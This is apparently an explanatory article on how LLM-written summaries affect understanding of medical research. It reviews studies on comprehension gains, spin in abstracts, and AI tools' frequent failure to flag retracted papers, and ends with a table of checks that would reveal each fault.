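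In the invented trial, this kind of error would add to the abstract's spin. A summary could turn the claim that the treatment "improved recovery in patients under 50" into "the treatment helps people under 50 recover". Someone who checked the summary against the abstract could notice that change, but not the exaggeration already in the abstract.

### What readers gain from simpler summaries

Most people can't easily read a medical paper, so without an LLM's summary they often wouldn't understand it at all. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google tested the company's Gemini 1.5 Flash in a randomised study of 4,563 people. Participants read either an original passage or Gemini's simpler version, then answered multiple-choice questions about it.

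Readers of the simpler versions answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for the originals. The gain was much larger for biomedical papers, at 14.6 percentage points. Readers also became more confident in their answers, and the benefit remained when they could not look back at the text.

*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study with a newer model, compared an LLM with good human writing. In the study, 50 Americans without medical training read summaries of Cochrane reviews, which combine the results of many trials and have a strong reputation. Each person read three plain-language summaries written by the reviews' authors or editors. For three other reviews, they first asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 questions, and it then wrote a summary for them.

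Participants scored an average of 9.8 on comprehension questions after reading GPT-5.2's summaries and 9.0 after reading the experts' summaries. Twenty-seven people did better with GPT-5.2 and 13 did worse. Participants also asked the chatbot questions, which may explain part of the gain, and everyone read the experts' summaries first, so practice may have helped too. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people understood human-written summaries better than LLM-written ones, so it is not settled whether LLMs explain medical research better than people do.

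Readers' ratings of a summary were almost unrelated to how well they understood it, so finding a summary clear and informative is weak evidence of having understood it.

When summaries were tailored to individual readers, a smaller share of their claims could be confirmed. When GPT-5.2 had no information about the reader, 97.6% of its simplified claims had support in the original abstract. This fell to 95.2% when it had the reader's profile. The drop was larger for the background explanations it added, such as what a disease does to the body. An automated check against other medical papers confirmed 64% of these without the profile and 51% with it. The unconfirmed explanations were not necessarily false, because the check looked at only five short extracts for each claim.

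These benefits are real, but the questions tested only whether people had understood the text, which could still be wrong. A clear summary of the invented trial's abstract would help more people understand its claim that the treatment works for the under-50s. *From complexity to clarity* reports that simpler, AI-written summaries improve readers' understanding and their impressions of the scientists. That is welcome when the research is sound, but a clear summary can also improve readers' impressions of scientists who have exaggerated their results.

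### Papers that journals have withdrawn

Journals retract a paper when they learn that its findings are unreliable or that its authors broke the rules, as *Cureus* did with the article that cited an invented disease. The paper usually stays online with a notice attached, but copies elsewhere may lack it.

In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) estimates that a public collection of scientific papers used to train LLMs contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. Gracia used an AI model to read and classify the texts, and co-founded a company that develops related tools. Some of the papers were retracted for plagiarism or duplicate publication, which has little bearing on whether their findings are true.

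Models that answer from training alone rarely identify retracted papers. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Thelwall gave the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers to three models that could not search the web: GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The papers had all attracted a lot of attention, so there was a good chance that the models' training data included news of the retractions. The models still described 82% to 88% of the papers as not retracted.

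In an earlier test, Thelwall's team had ChatGPT evaluate 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned these problems, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. Thelwall told The Scientist, in *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, that the team did not ask about retractions directly because an ordinary user wouldn't. ChatGPT rated most of the papers as world-leading or internationally excellent.

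In 2025, searching the web often didn't stop AI tools from citing retracted papers, even though retractions are public. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why.

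ChatGPT 5 did best, answering correctly all five times for 8 of the 15 retracted papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, all made specifically for research, did so for none. The test was strict, because one wrong answer in five meant failure, and calling a retracted paper "heavily criticised" counted as wrong. The overviews matter most to someone who just wants to know about a topic, and depending on the tool, they included 2 to 8 of the 15 papers without a warning.

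Retracted papers can also affect answers about stem cells, where many of the other sources are clinics. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem cell paper. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. DeepSeek's count may be low only because it failed to find the papers.

Using retracted papers without saying so is easier to fix than spin, because lists of retracted papers already exist. In June 2025, Consensus used 18 of 21 retracted papers in its answers without mentioning the retractions, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article in the AI Incident Database. The company then added retraction data from publishers and other sources, and a later test found only five. Gracia's experiments with corrected EU laws also suggest that labels help models identify corrections. Without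 labels, five models picked the corrected passage over the original 53% of the time, about as often as by guessing. When the passages were dated and the correction was labelled, the four larger models picked it at least 99% of the time.

Chatbots are unreliable at checking a list of references for retracted papers. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list that included papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a very large number of retractions. Retraction Watch reports that, on average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers and wrongly described almost 18% of Boldt's other papers as retracted. The author's name may have influenced their answers.

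### What would reveal each fault

Opening the cited page is enough for some of these problems but not for others.

| Fault | What a reader would need |
|---|---|
| The summary is broader than the paper | The abstract, or the full paper if the abstract leaves out the limits |
| The authors describe a non-significant result as a success | The result for the primary outcome, which may appear only in the full paper |
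| The authors lead with a favourable subgroup | The full paper for the overall result, and the trial registration to see whether they had planned to study that subgroup |
| The authors changed the primary outcome after seeing the data | The trial registration |
| The journal has retracted the paper | The journal's own page or a database of retractions |
| Other trials found no benefit | The wider literature, ideally a systematic review |

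The first and fifth checks take a few minutes and little expertise. The others are harder because many papers are behind a paywall, and registrations are free to read but technical. In the invented trial, a reader would have to find the registration, see that the primary outcome was recovery among all patients, and then look for that figure in the paper.

Software could do part of this work. Ajdovec and colleagues tested whether LLMs small enough to run on a single graphics card could tell when a trial's reported outcome differs from its primary one. The task requires some medical knowledge. For example, "glycaemic control" is an acceptable description of a particular blood sugar test, but "pain" is not a full report of "pain severity and knee range of motion".

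Three models voting together were right for 90% of 2,496 pairs of outcomes, but a program that always answered "different" would have been right for about 79%. About one in ten of the models' explanations contained something made up. The models were several years old, and Ajdovec and colleagues recommend trying larger ones.

Even a perfect check of one paper can't show whether its result will hold up. If 20 teams test a useless treatment, one of them will probably get a significant result by chance, and that team can publish an honest paper with no spin, no changed outcome and no reason for a retraction. If the other 19 teams never publish, a literature search won't find their results, though trial registries may list some of their studies.
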